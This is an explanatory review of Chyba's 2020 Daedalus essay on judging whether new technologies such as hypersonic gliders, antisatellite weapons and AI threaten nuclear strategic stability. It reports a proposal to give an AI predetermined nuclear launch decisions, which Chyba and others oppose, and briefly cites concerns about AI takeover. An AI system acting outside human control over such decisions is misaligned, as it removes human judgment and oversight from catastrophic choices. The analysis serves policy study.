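# Christopher Chyba's "New Technologies &amp; Strategic Stability" (Daedalus, 2020)

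## What does Chyba argue, and what does "strategic stability" mean in the essay?

*New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, by Christopher Chyba, is an essay on how governments can judge whether a new technology makes nuclear war more or less likely. It was published in the Spring 2020 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Chyba argues that a new technology may threaten or strengthen strategic stability (roughly, the condition in which nuclear powers do not end up using their weapons). He therefore thinks governments should work through its possible effects systematically, one adversary at a time, before most of its deployment has taken place. The essay provides questions about how fast a technology spreads and how it affects deterrence and decisions in a crisis. Chyba hopes the exercise will lead to wiser choices and give people better grounds to argue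 for restraint, transparency or control.

The assessment has to specify the adversaries because a technology's effect depends on who deploys it, how, and against what forces. Chyba gives an example from before the nuclear age. The British navy's introduction of the aircraft carrier in 1917 did not by itself upset the naval order, because the British long treated the carrier as a scout for their battleships. The Japanese and US navies saw that carriers could change the nature of sea power and deployed them accordingly.

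Chyba is a professor of astrophysical sciences and international affairs at Princeton who has studied Jupiter's moon Europa. According to Princeton, Chyba served on the White House national security and science staffs in President Clinton's first term, advised President Obama on science from 2009 to 2017, and worked in the White House science office again from January 2023 to January 2025. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences notes in *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age* that Chyba and Robert Legvold, a political scientist at Columbia University, co-chaired the project behind the *Dædalus* issue and edited its fourteen essays.

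### Deterrence in outline

The weapons at issue are mainly long-range missiles with nuclear warheads. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are launched from underground silos or truck-like vehicles, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) from submarines. In *Strategic Stability & Nuclear War*, their conclusion to the *Daedalus* issue, Chyba and Legvold (2020) cite estimates that an American submarine can deliver a 455-kiloton warhead over six thousand miles to within a football field's length of its target. Such a warhead is about thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A missile launched from closer range might arrive in only six to ten minutes. A single 750-kiloton warhead over Midtown Manhattan would kill more than 1.8 million people almost immediately, not counting deaths from fires and radiation.

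Missile defences can stop only a small number of such warheads, so the major powers rely on the threat of retaliation. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. A second-strike force is the weapons that would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. If both sides have a second-strike force large enough to destroy the other's society, neither can gain by attacking first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction (MAD). Linton Brooks, who negotiated the 1991 strategic arms treaty for the United States, finds the situation frightening and unsatisfactory, but in *The End of Arms Control?* (2020) he calls it "a fact to be accepted and managed".

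Much then depends on whether the second-strike force really would survive, and here Chyba gives a second example of deployment changing a technology's effect. During the Cold War both superpowers learned to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Suppose a missile with six warheads sits in a silo that the enemy can hit. The enemy can spend one or two warheads and destroy six, which is a temptation to strike first. Put the same missile on a submarine that the enemy cannot find and the temptation goes away. (Not all of the danger does, since the extra warheads may still make the enemy fear an overwhelming first strike.)

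### The definition, part by part

The idea of strategic stability came out of this reasoning about who would gain by striking first. In *Contemplating Strategic Stability in a New Multipolar Nuclear World*, a 2019 paper for the same project, Legvold credits it to Bernard Brodie, Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter, three American strategists of the early Cold War. Schelling worried particularly that fear could be self-reinforcing. As Acton (2013) explains in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, a state that expects a nuclear attack may decide that waiting is riskier than striking, even though it never wanted the war.

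People have since used the term more broadly. Acton reports three senses collected by Edward Warner, an American arms control official. The narrowest concerns incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and the broadest is a peaceful and harmonious world. Chyba accepts that every definition is contested and chooses one close to the narrowest, made up of crisis stability and arms race stability.

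Crisis stability means that states do not escalate to nuclear use in a crisis, even when they are already fighting a conventional war. It depends partly on leaders deciding against using nuclear weapons first because they recognise that devastating retaliation would follow. Anything that makes retaliation look doubtful, such as a way to find and destroy an opponent's second-strike force, weakens that restraint.

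Chyba also requires a stable situation to withstand mistakes. Leaders might act on false or misread information, whether planted by an adversary or accidental, and a crisis can make both more likely. Command and control might also break down. This is the system of people, procedures and communications through which leaders order nuclear use and prevent any use they have not ordered. The threat of retaliation cannot deter such errors, because nobody has chosen to run the risk.

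Steps that reduce one of these dangers can worsen another. In Acton's example, a government disperses its mobile missiles in a crisis. This makes the missiles harder to destroy, which should reduce the pressure to fire them early. But dispersal can look like preparation for war, and it raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch, especially if leaders have given field commanders advance authority to fire. Chyba makes the general point that a technology may improve some aspects of stability while damaging others. The definition gives no rule for combining these effects into a single score.

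Arms race stability exists when states have incentives to avoid action-reaction cycles of weapons-building. Such cycles cost money, but they matter to Chyba chiefly because they can lead to deployments that make a first strike more tempting. Acton goes further and treats the two kinds of stability as one phenomenon on different timescales, since a state that fears for its nuclear forces may fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, or build more over several years. Acton's best example is from early 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. The news partly prompted the decision to send missiles to Cuba.

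Chyba's definition is nonetheless wider than Acton's. Acton would reserve "instability" for what states do out of fear that an adversary may use nuclear weapons first, whereas Chyba counts any path to nuclear use. Chyba includes biotechnology among his concerns partly because a state might answer a devastating biological attack with nuclear weapons, a case outside Acton's definition. The wider definition covers more dangers, but it also makes "destabilising" less precise, since the word then applies to technologies that work in quite different ways.

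Chyba sets aside the broad non-nuclear senses of the term, in which stability means a security environment where states are not tempted to go to war at all. (Brooks observes that the Russian government sometimes uses the term almost as a synonym for national security policy.) In an endnote, Chyba also excludes escalation after a first nuclear use. He agrees that such escalation would be important if it happened, and cites the strategist Herman Kahn's forty-four-rung escalation ladder, but the essay considers only the first use itself. Under this definition, helping leaders halt a nuclear war already under way would not make a communications system stabilizing.

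In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) doubts that the United States consistently wanted stability in this sense. He points to a memo that Schelling wrote for President Kennedy in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Schelling proposed that any use of nuclear weapons should serve to frighten Soviet leaders by raising the risk, and that destroying targets should be incidental. In a book written at about the same time, he argued for arms control and mutual vulnerability. Gavin argues that American policy adopted both ideas and that they are in tension.

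This seems to me to limit what the definition can do, though Chyba anticipates some of the problem. He grants that a technology's proponents may knowingly prefer military advantage to stability in the near term, and replies that they still need to understand and weigh what they would be giving up. That is a fair answer to a government that has overlooked the risks, but it will do little to persuade one that regards them as useful.

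### What counts as a new technology

Chyba calls a technology new if no military has yet openly deployed it on a significant scale, so its effects on stability are still mostly in the future. American ground-based interceptors, which try to hit incoming warheads in the middle of their flight, do not count as new by this definition. The United States had forty-four of them when Brooks wrote in the same issue. Chyba concedes that adding many more, improving their ability to tell warheads from decoys, or even announcing a change of doctrine could have serious consequences. But so could improvements to many other weapons already in service, and the essay leaves all of these out for practical reasons.

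Chyba includes cyber weapons, which is a little surprising because states have reportedly used them already, against uranium centrifuges and in national elections. He includes them because their greatest potential effect in war remains undemonstrated. One could say much the same of a greatly enlarged missile defence, which he leaves out, so the boundary is partly a matter of convenience. The boundary matters little, however, because Chyba still uses missile defence as an example when explaining the questions.

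The resulting list is long. It includes AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and cryptography, which are not themselves weapons but have many military uses, as well as anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic missiles, and surveillance systems that might track mobile missiles. Chyba shortens the list by considering only technologies that could be significantly deployed within twenty years, which probably removes only one item, the detection of submerged submarines by the antineutrinos from their reactors. He also considers only the major nuclear powers, which removes new laser methods of enriching uranium. These might help more countries get nuclear weapons but would be unlikely to change the major powers' own arsenals much in that time.

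The second restriction limits the essay more than the first. Chyba's account of deliberate restraint assumes that each side can retaliate devastatingly after being attacked, and Legvold doubts that this standard suits countries that may not be able to build a secure second-strike force any time soon. Most of these countries belong to the pairs of states that the essay leaves aside. Chyba points out that stability depends on what leaders believe as well as on what is true, so even among the major powers, a very imperfect system might still upset it.

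### Are the Cold War concepts under strain?

Chyba uses a definition of strategic stability inherited from the Cold War and leaves open whether any given technology is stabilising or destabilising, although he asks readers to look "especially" for destabilising effects. His argument doesn't require the view that technology has overtaken Cold War thinking. He and Legvold make the stronger claims in the two pieces they wrote together.

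Legvold and Chyba (2020) write in their introduction, *The Search for Strategic Stability in a New Nuclear Era*, that key concepts are "either under stress or undergoing unpredictable change". Even MAD seems to some people "too narrow or too imperiled" to support crisis stability. They blame a combination of developments, including technology and the number of rivals. The Cold War had one dominant nuclear relationship, whereas now the United States faces China as well as Russia, and India faces both China and Pakistan. Measures aimed at one country alarm others. For example, Russia and China see US defences against North Korean missiles as the beginnings of a defence against themselves.

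Nuclear and conventional forces have also become harder to separate. American and Russian planners want to combine nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons in a single approach to deterrence, and a country targeted by a fast missile that might carry either kind of warhead cannot tell which one is coming. This strains the older idea of strategic stability but perhaps does not defeat it, since the concept can be widened to include conventional weapons able to destroy nuclear forces. Acton had already argued in 2013 that any full description of strategic stability must include them.

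Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow were also disappearing. Half a century of negotiation had given the two governments a shared understanding of nuclear dangers, which Legvold and Chyba argue no other pair of nuclear states has. According to defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. China now has around 620 warheads, compared with the estimate of about 290 that Chyba and Legvold gave in 2020.

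In the conclusion to the issue, Chyba and Legvold go further than the introduction does. They describe the new technologies as ones "whose characteristics overall seem likely to be destabilizing", and expect them to make nuclear forces and their command systems appear more vulnerable. They also think the trends reinforce one another, since the new technologies are likely to arrive without accompanying arms control.

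That "overall" is an expert judgement about a long and mixed list of technologies. Chyba and Legvold do not go through them one by one and add up the effects. The project also started with this concern. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences says it began from the view that the foundations of the Cold War nuclear order had eroded dramatically. Legvold's 2019 paper, which drew on discussions in a working group that included Chyba, makes a more limited claim. Most of the group thought a secure second-strike force remained central to stability between the United States and Russia, and potentially between the United States and China, but doubted whether it would stay secure without some effort to deal with the developments now threatening it.

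## How does the essay judge whether a technology is destabilising?

The essay sets out eleven questions to ask about a technology, rather than a formula. The questions fall into three groups, which Chyba calls axes: how fast the technology advances and spreads, what it means for deterrence and defence, and how it could affect leaders' decisions in a crisis.

### Why deployment matters as much as the device

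Aircraft carriers upset the old naval order only after navies had built enough of them and learned to use them as more than scouts. Chyba notes that whether a state adopts a technology that fully depends partly on money and organisation, and partly on how much the technology would disrupt existing military practice or the standing of the people in charge. An analyst therefore can't infer much about a technology's effect on stability from a working prototype alone.

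A hypothetical example shows how strongly multiple-warhead missiles in silos can tempt a rival to attack. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim still has 50 with which to retaliate.

If each missile now carries ten warheads, two warheads can destroy ten. The attacker can hit all 100 silos with 200 warheads from just twenty missiles, leaving the victim with nothing and keeping 800 warheads in reserve. Each side can make the same calculation about the other, so each also has a reason to fear waiting. A real attack would go less neatly, since some missiles would fail and the victim might launch before the warheads landed. If both sides move the same missiles to submarines that nobody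 can find, such an attack is no longer possible because the attacker has nothing to aim at.

### Pace and diffusion

In the first group of four questions, Chyba begins by asking whether the technology is a weapon system or an enabling technology. AI is an enabling technology, while a hypersonic glide vehicle is a weapon system, which a rocket boosts before it glides and manoeuvres to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. The distinction matters mainly for arms control, since inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can police a technique used throughout the economy.

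Chyba next asks how quickly the technology is likely to spread among the major nuclear powers, given its cost, complexity, commercial uses and reliance on know-how that is hard to write down. Biotechnology is getting exponentially cheaper and companies have strong reasons to pursue it, so its continued spread among these powers seems inevitable to Chyba. Rapid spread may help stability by reducing the advantage of acquiring a technology first, but the effect depends on each side's forces. For instance, if two rivals both learned to find mobile missiles on land, a country that kept most of its warheads on such missiles would lose far more than one that kept them at sea.

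Later writers stress different effects of diffusion. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, argues that new technologies are more likely to strengthen defences or ease rivals' fears of each other if diffusion is combined with arms control that limits the qualities of weapons rather than their numbers. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, worry that the spread of technologies to more states complicates mutual deterrence, which classic theory treated as a relationship between two rivals. Both could be right, since diffusion can narrow the gap between existing rivals while creating new rivals. Chyba asks only about the gap, because the essay deals only with the major nuclear powers.

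Some advances are also much easier to hide than others. Rivals can see the tests a state needs to develop even a minimally credible defence against long-range missiles, but without well-placed spies they may not learn of its cyber weapons, or of AI advances made inside its government, until these are used, and perhaps not even then. Chyba asks about this because a state that cannot see an adversary's progress is more likely to assume the worst, and may adopt a posture in which it would use nuclear weapons more readily.

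The last question in this group is whether the technology is advancing faster than states can negotiate rules for it. Like Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, Chyba defines arms control broadly, as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Some forms of this cooperation take time to negotiate. Monitoring under New START, for example, reassured Russia and the United States that neither had a secret advantage. Negotiators would struggle to provide similar reassurance about a technology that changed substantially during the talks.

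### Deterrence and defence

A technology can lead to nuclear war even if it is useless for a first strike. Chyba therefore asks whether an attack with it could do enough damage to provoke a nuclear response, again using biotechnology as the example. In 2010 the Obama administration declined to declare that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, and Chyba says one important reason was the threat of advanced biological weapons. Whether an attack would provoke a nuclear response depends, at least formally, on the nuclear doctrine of the country under attack, so a new government could change the answer without any change in the technology.

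Chyba also asks how easily the victim of an attack could tell who was responsible. Missiles are relatively easy to trace because tracking systems will probably identify the launch point. High-energy laser attacks may be harder to attribute, and some biological and cyber attacks very hard. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous is harder to deter. But the attacker may be wrong, and the victim might identify a culprit through forensics or settle on one for other reasons. A severe attack launched in the hope of avoiding retaliation could then lead to nuclear use.

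One question Chyba asks is whether an adversary could mistake use of the technology, even defensive use, for preparation for a first strike. Suppose a country discovers an intruder in the computers that control its early-warning satellites. The intruder might be gathering intelligence, trying to weaken the country's conventional forces during a conventional war, or preparing for a nuclear first strike, and the country may have no good way to tell which.

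The fourth question in this group is whether credible defences against the technology exist, and whether they would be stabilising. A good defence can discourage an attack by making it likely to fail. It can also let leaders wait before retaliating, or limit the damage enough that a nuclear reply would seem disproportionate. Better disease surveillance does all this without threatening anyone. Better cyber defence is usually stabilising too, though an adversary might see some "active" forms as escalation.

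Missile defence is harder to judge because it could stabilise one relationship and destabilise another. Chyba thinks it might help deter North Korea, which had very few long-range missiles in 2020. But China could worry that the United States would destroy most of China's missiles in a first strike and use interceptors to stop the few that survived. This difference is one reason Chyba insists on naming the adversary.

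### Decisions in a crisis

The final three questions concern what leaders might do under pressure. Chyba asks whether the technology improves a first strike so much that an adversary would be more likely to launch first, or to retaliate with less deliberation, for example on warning of an attack. The historical example is multiple warheads combined with guidance accurate enough to destroy even heavily protected targets.

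A technology might also change how much time leaders have, or how well they understand what is happening. An attacker could jam early-warning satellites, or feed false data into the link between the satellites and the people who rely on them. Either could lead to a premature or mistaken nuclear launch. But some technologies could make such deception harder. The weapons expert Lora Saalman has suggested that China is pursuing quantum encryption partly to stop an enemy inserting false signals during an American first strike. This may be part of why China launched the Micius satellite in 2016 to demonstrate quantum-encrypted transmission from space.

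Chyba's last question is whether a particular deployment would meet the criteria for "normal accidents". The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes four failures there. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them, but the combination produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and over half the reactor core melted.

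Perrow identifies two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. The second is tight coupling, where effects spread too fast for people to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so somebody can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and engineers can usually understand why it failed. Perrow classes military early warning as both complex and tightly coupled. He calls accidents in such systems "normal" because the design makes them possible however hard people try to prevent them, though they may be very rare.

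The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces. He found that organisations often failed to learn from accidents, partly because groups within them put their own interests ahead of safety, and argued that backup systems may do more harm than good. New equipment can also cause false alarms. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, operators in the early days of long-range radar mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. A false alarm like this could combine with other small failures, though it isn't necessarily a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

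How much a "yes" to this question matters depends on whether better engineering can help. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk, but they find Perrow too pessimistic. They agree with him that added safety devices can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. But designers can make systems simpler or more loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

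This objection barely weakens Chyba's question, because the question is about a deployment rather than the technology itself. A government that answered "yes" could still change the design, perhaps by keeping a new surveillance system separate from the equipment that sends launch orders.

### How well does the method work?

Chyba gives no weights for the questions and no rule for combining the answers when they conflict. In the missile defence example, an analyst could answer every question correctly and still not know whether the benefit against North Korea was worth the harm to relations with China. But Chyba's stated aim is more modest. He wants to make a systematic assessment more likely, and expects that others might modify the framework or add to it. The framework can succeed as a checklist by alerting a government to a danger it had missed, even if it cannot settle what the government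 should do.

Chyba also says that the three groups "overlap and inform one another". Cyber weapons, for example, raise concerns about secret progress, attribution and mistaken intentions, all partly because outsiders find them hard to observe. The overlap is mostly harmless in a checklist, but someone who counted the worrying answers to get a score would be counting much the same property three times.

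Chyba is surely right to count perceptions, but doing so makes it hard to establish that a technology isn't destabilising, because an adversary might always fear one that doesn't work. To answer the framework's questions well, analysts would need evidence about what particular leaders believe, and the framework doesn't explain how to get it.

Krause, Peh and Warren (2025), in *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, call Chyba's framework useful but think it could be "better integrated" into more general mechanisms. They ask instead whether a technology changes states' real or perceived advantages, how much uncertainty it creates, and how it affects communication between states. This groups Chyba's concerns about secret progress and mistaken intentions under uncertainty, and treats communication between rivals separately. Their framework loses some detail and,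 like Chyba's, doesn't resolve cases where the questions have conflicting answers. They describe it as a guide that is not meant to be determinative.

Chyba's refusal to produce a total score seems reasonable, because a total would depend heavily on the choice of measures. For the Modern War Institute's *Strategic Upheaval, Overhyped, or Something in Between?*, ten experts scored cyber and space technologies, and Marina Favaro added the results across five measures, including maturity, difficulty of countering and effect on crises. AI-trained cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles were among the top five. But Favaro acknowledges that other measures could give a different ranking from the same data, and that even experts are susceptible to hype.

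### The Hague report's three pathways

Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, start from military tasks. They examine how a technology could help a state carry out a first strike, disrupt an enemy's command and control, or protect a second-strike force. They consider these three pathways for hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, space systems and AI.

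To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker must find hidden and mobile launchers, avoid detection while preparing, and have enough weapons to hit some targets more than once. A faster missile meets only part of these requirements. Chyba also considers how each side might reason. The state with the new technology may believe that a first strike would work, while its rival may fear one.

None of Chyba's eleven questions is directly about whether a technology's owner would become more willing to attack. This looks like a gap, and Krause and colleagues cite a wargame in which players became overconfident about their own cyber weapons. However, the Hague pathways don't cover how fast a technology spreads or whether rivals can anticipate it, both of which Chyba asks about. They also leave out biological attacks that might provoke a nuclear response.

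Ellison and colleagues surveyed twenty-five experts, who scored each technology's impact from 1 to 5 for eight tasks. 68% gave hypersonic weapons a 4 or 5 for first strikes, but only 16% did so for disrupting an enemy's targeting and analysis. For AI, the figures were 24% and 66%. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. With so few experts, one person's answer can move a figure by four percentage points or more. The scores measure the size of an effect, not whether it is stabilising. 47% gave space systems a 4 or 5 for protecting assets, but that protection could make retaliation more certain or encourage an attacker to think it could survive retaliation.

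## What does the essay find about hypersonic weapons, antisatellite weapons and AI?

Chyba argues that hypersonic weapons may not shorten a country's warning of attack as much as people fear, but they could hide the attacker's target. An attack on satellites in a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear war. AI could help a country track an opponent's mobile missiles from space, and even a system that did this badly might push the opponent towards firing early.

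Chyba took the examples from a list of technologies that Jim Mattis, then US Secretary of Defense, gave the Senate in 2018. Mattis said these technologies would ensure that America could "fight and win wars of the future".

### Hypersonic weapons

The warheads on ordinary long-range missiles already exceed the hypersonic threshold of Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound), re-entering the atmosphere at up to 29,000 kilometres an hour, or about Mach 24. The new feature of hypersonic glide vehicles is their flight path. Tracy (2026) explains in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* that a ballistic missile relies on the speed its rocket gave it, whereas a glide vehicle uses lift from the air to stay up and to steer. The glide vehicle loses speed and range when it steers.

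Some of the framework's questions have fairly reassuring answers for hypersonic gliders. They have spread quickly among the major powers, but each power has to test its gliders, so Chyba expects rivals to have a fair idea of one another's progress and some time to respond.

The main fear about hypersonic gliders is that they would reduce warning time. Joshua Pollack, the editor of *Nonproliferation Review*, wrote in 2015 that a perceived loss of decision time was encouraging the Chinese military to consider riskier nuclear postures, including keeping forces on higher alert and submarines continually on patrol. Chyba asks whether American gliders would arrive sooner than the missiles America already has. According to the Chinese nuclear expert Li Bin, a warhead from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away takes only fourteen minutes to arrive.

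The submarine's warhead averages about 17,000 kilometres an hour, so a glider would have to average about Mach 14 to match it. Many gliders fly faster than Mach 5, or about 6,000 kilometres an hour, but a glider would need forty minutes to cover the same distance at that speed and twenty minutes at Mach 10.

However, warning time depends on how soon sensors detect a weapon as well as on its flight time, and many analysts have claimed that existing sensors would struggle to detect gliders. Gliders could therefore still reduce warning time, but their speed alone wouldn't be the cause. Chyba wants military analysts to work out in which scenarios, if any, gliders would leave leaders less time than submarine-launched missiles already do.

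Chyba also takes up a different worry, raised by Dean Wilkening, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, that would apply even if gliders were slow. Because a glider can turn, the country under attack may not know the target until the last few minutes. Suppose the United States fires conventional gliders at a Chinese base that has only conventional weapons. If Chinese leaders can't rule out that the gliders are heading for their nuclear forces, they may feel pressure to launch nuclear missiles while the gliders are still in the air.

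The war in Ukraine has shown how easily people can misidentify an unfamiliar missile. In November 2024, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in Dnipro. Tracy reports that Ukrainian officials first said it was an intercontinental missile, a type that countries deploy only to carry nuclear warheads. It was actually a shorter-range ballistic missile. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to fire in reply, but a nuclear power could make the same mistake before the missile landed.

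Ukraine has also shot down hypersonic weapons during the war, although General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told the Senate in 2020 that "there is no defense against hypersonic". Russia first used the Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that reaches somewhere between Mach 5 and Mach 10, in March 2022. In May 2023 a Ukrainian crew shot one down with an American Patriot system, using a type of interceptor that dates from the late 1990s. Less than two weeks later Ukraine stopped a volley of six. According to Tracy, Ukraine has reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept the Kinzhal. By the end of 2024 it had also reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third of the Tsirkons that Russia had used. The Tsirkon is a hypersonic cruise missile that slows down as it dives through the dense air near its target.

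These figures are strong evidence against the idea of an unstoppable weapon, but weaker evidence about nuclear stability. The Kinzhal flies only about 500 kilometres after its release and may manoeuvre less than other hypersonic missiles. Neither it nor the Tsirkon is a long-range glider like Russia's Avangard. Most of the missiles also got through, which would be catastrophic if they carried nuclear warheads.

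More broadly, Tracy finds that officials and analysts stopped calling these weapons revolutionary soon after Russia used them. That may calm some fears, but leaders can't count on a similar correction for nuclear-armed gliders, because nobody would see them used until a nuclear war had begun.

### The proposal for automated retaliation

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two scholars with the US Air Force, suggested that the United States might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". They feared that the Avangard, or a stealthy nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia was developing, might leave American leaders too little time to respond. They also thought any arms control agreement on hypersonic weapons would have to include several countries and would probably fail.

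America's missile submarines would probably survive a surprise attack, so the weak point is that there might be no one left to order them to fire. Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter such an attack by making retaliation certain. Chyba accepts that they were trying to protect stability, but objects that they would put weapons capable of ending human civilisation under an AI's control. Chyba also thinks the American system, interacting with the new Russian weapons, would probably meet the criteria for normal accidents.

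Lowther and McGiffin noted a resemblance to Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system. Horowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that accounts of Perimeter differ. According to most, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to attack. Even Perimeter seems to have left the last step to people.

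A 1983 incident suggests why that might matter. A Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors it was a malfunction. A machine with predetermined responses would leave no room for such a judgment. Horowitz adds that engineers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks because there is so little real data. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, want to keep human judgment in such critical decisions.

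Horowitz doubts that militaries will fully automate warning, because they want reliable weapons and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. More limited use of AI might even help, since recognising a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, expects the United States to use AI first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. A person may then still decide whether to fire, but would rely on information from an AI.

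### Antisatellite weapons

China tested an antisatellite weapon in 2007 and India tested one in 2019, as Trinkunas and Lin note. In 2018 the US Director of National Intelligence judged that Russian and Chinese antisatellite weapons would begin to be usable within several years. These were likely to be ground-launched missiles, but both countries were also working on directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, to blind satellites. In a war, both kinds of weapon would be meant to offset the advantage that American forces get from space.

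Chyba takes from James Acton an example of how a sensible conventional decision could lead to nuclear war. Suppose the United States and China are fighting in East Asia, and American defences are using early-warning satellites to help stop Chinese conventional missiles. China might attack the satellites so that more of its missiles get through. But the United States also relies on them to detect a nuclear attack, so American leaders could conclude that China was disabling them before a nuclear strike. Chyba says various paths to nuclear escalation would then exist. For instance, the United States might put its nuclear forces on alert, and Chinese leaders might take that as preparation for a first strike.

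Trinkunas and Lin still see this danger in 2026, with satellites and with any other communications network or sensor that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. They think misreading is especially likely early in a war.

A 2015 Pentagon paper listed ways to keep satellite services running under attack, including replacing lost satellites quickly. Chyba argues that such measures should also be judged by whether they would reassure leaders in a crisis. A missile attack on the United States would take about thirty minutes. If early-warning satellites failed and replacements took several hours to reach orbit, American leaders would not know during those hours whether missiles were coming. The ability to replace satellites might discourage some attacks, but it would do little to reassure leaders who were already afraid.

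Chyba prefers satellites that can survive an attack or keep working after losses. Destroying three satellites would remove half of a warning system made up of six large ones, but would make little difference to a system of three hundred small ones. An attacker would then have less reason to strike, and the other side's leaders would be less likely to panic. The Pentagon's other options included putting different functions on separate satellites and using deception.

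In Chyba's third example, large satellite constellations can make warning more reliable, but they can also watch the ground. A rival who sees hundreds of new satellites may not be sure how they will be used in a war.

### AI and the search for mobile missiles

AI has a far wider range of uses than hypersonic or antisatellite weapons, and Chyba expects its effects on stability to vary with the application. Companies drive much of its progress, at least in the United States, and all the major nuclear powers are committed to it.

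The essay mentions AI takeover once, while discussing whether AI is advancing too fast for arms control. Chyba writes that "some observers are asking" whether AI's pace will outstrip "human civilization's ability to prevent AI takeover". An endnote cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Chyba doesn't answer the question or predict a takeover. He then turns to the narrower topic of using AI to analyse satellite images.

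This case matters because Russia and China protect some of their land-based missiles by hiding them. No amount of concrete can protect a missile in a silo if a warhead of several hundred kilotons lands within a hundred metres. Both countries therefore put some missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide. The trucks have little protection, so these missiles are safe only while the enemy doesn't know where they are.

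To find mobile launchers, an opponent would need satellites that watched a huge road network almost continuously, in any weather. The satellites would produce far too many images for people to examine in time, so an AI would have to pick out the launchers. About 2,100 active satellites were orbiting the Earth in August 2019. SpaceX was planning 12,000 for its Starlink internet service, including more than 2,000 by the mid-2020s, and perhaps 42,000 eventually. It has since gone well past its mid-2020s target.

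Chyba uses Starlink, which doesn't watch the ground, to show that such numbers are possible. Other companies were already working on surveillance. Planet Labs had more than three hundred small satellites that photographed all of the Earth's land every day, in enough detail to show objects three to five metres across. Capella Space was launching radar satellites, which can image the ground through cloud, and promised sharper images of every place on Earth once an hour. None of this was enough to follow mobile missiles, because a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be 40 kilometres away by the next hourly image.

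An attacker that found a launcher would also have to hit it, and during the fourteen-minute flight in Li's example, the same launcher could move more than nine kilometres. Horowitz says an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once across a large country, send their locations to the attacking forces, and hit them before they moved too far. The other side would presumably be trying to hide them. Horowitz thinks an attacker would probably hesitate, but says the danger would grow if AI, communications and strike weapons improved faster than most experts expect.

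To have a good chance of destroying all of a country's launchers, an attacker would need a very high chance of destroying each one. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the attacker would have only about a 0.6% chance of destroying all 100. Even with a 99% chance against each launcher, at least one would survive about 63% of the time.

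These odds may not reassure the country under surveillance, because it can't be sure of the attacker's real success rate, and missile defences might stop the few missiles that survived. Chyba therefore thinks such a system would probably be destabilising even if it were imperfect and easy to disrupt. The owner could say that the satellites had another purpose, but rivals might assume that the purpose could change quickly. They had a recent precedent from 2019, when the United States said that its missile defence policy must address advanced Russian and Chinese weapons as well as North Korean and Iranian ones.

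Russia and China could respond in several ways, some safer than others. They could fill the roads with decoys, which would make a first strike harder but would complicate verifying how many missiles each side had. They could jam or blind the satellites, which might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Or they could adopt launch on warning, which means firing after they detect an attack but before it lands. That would keep the missiles from being destroyed on the ground but could turn a false alarm into a war.

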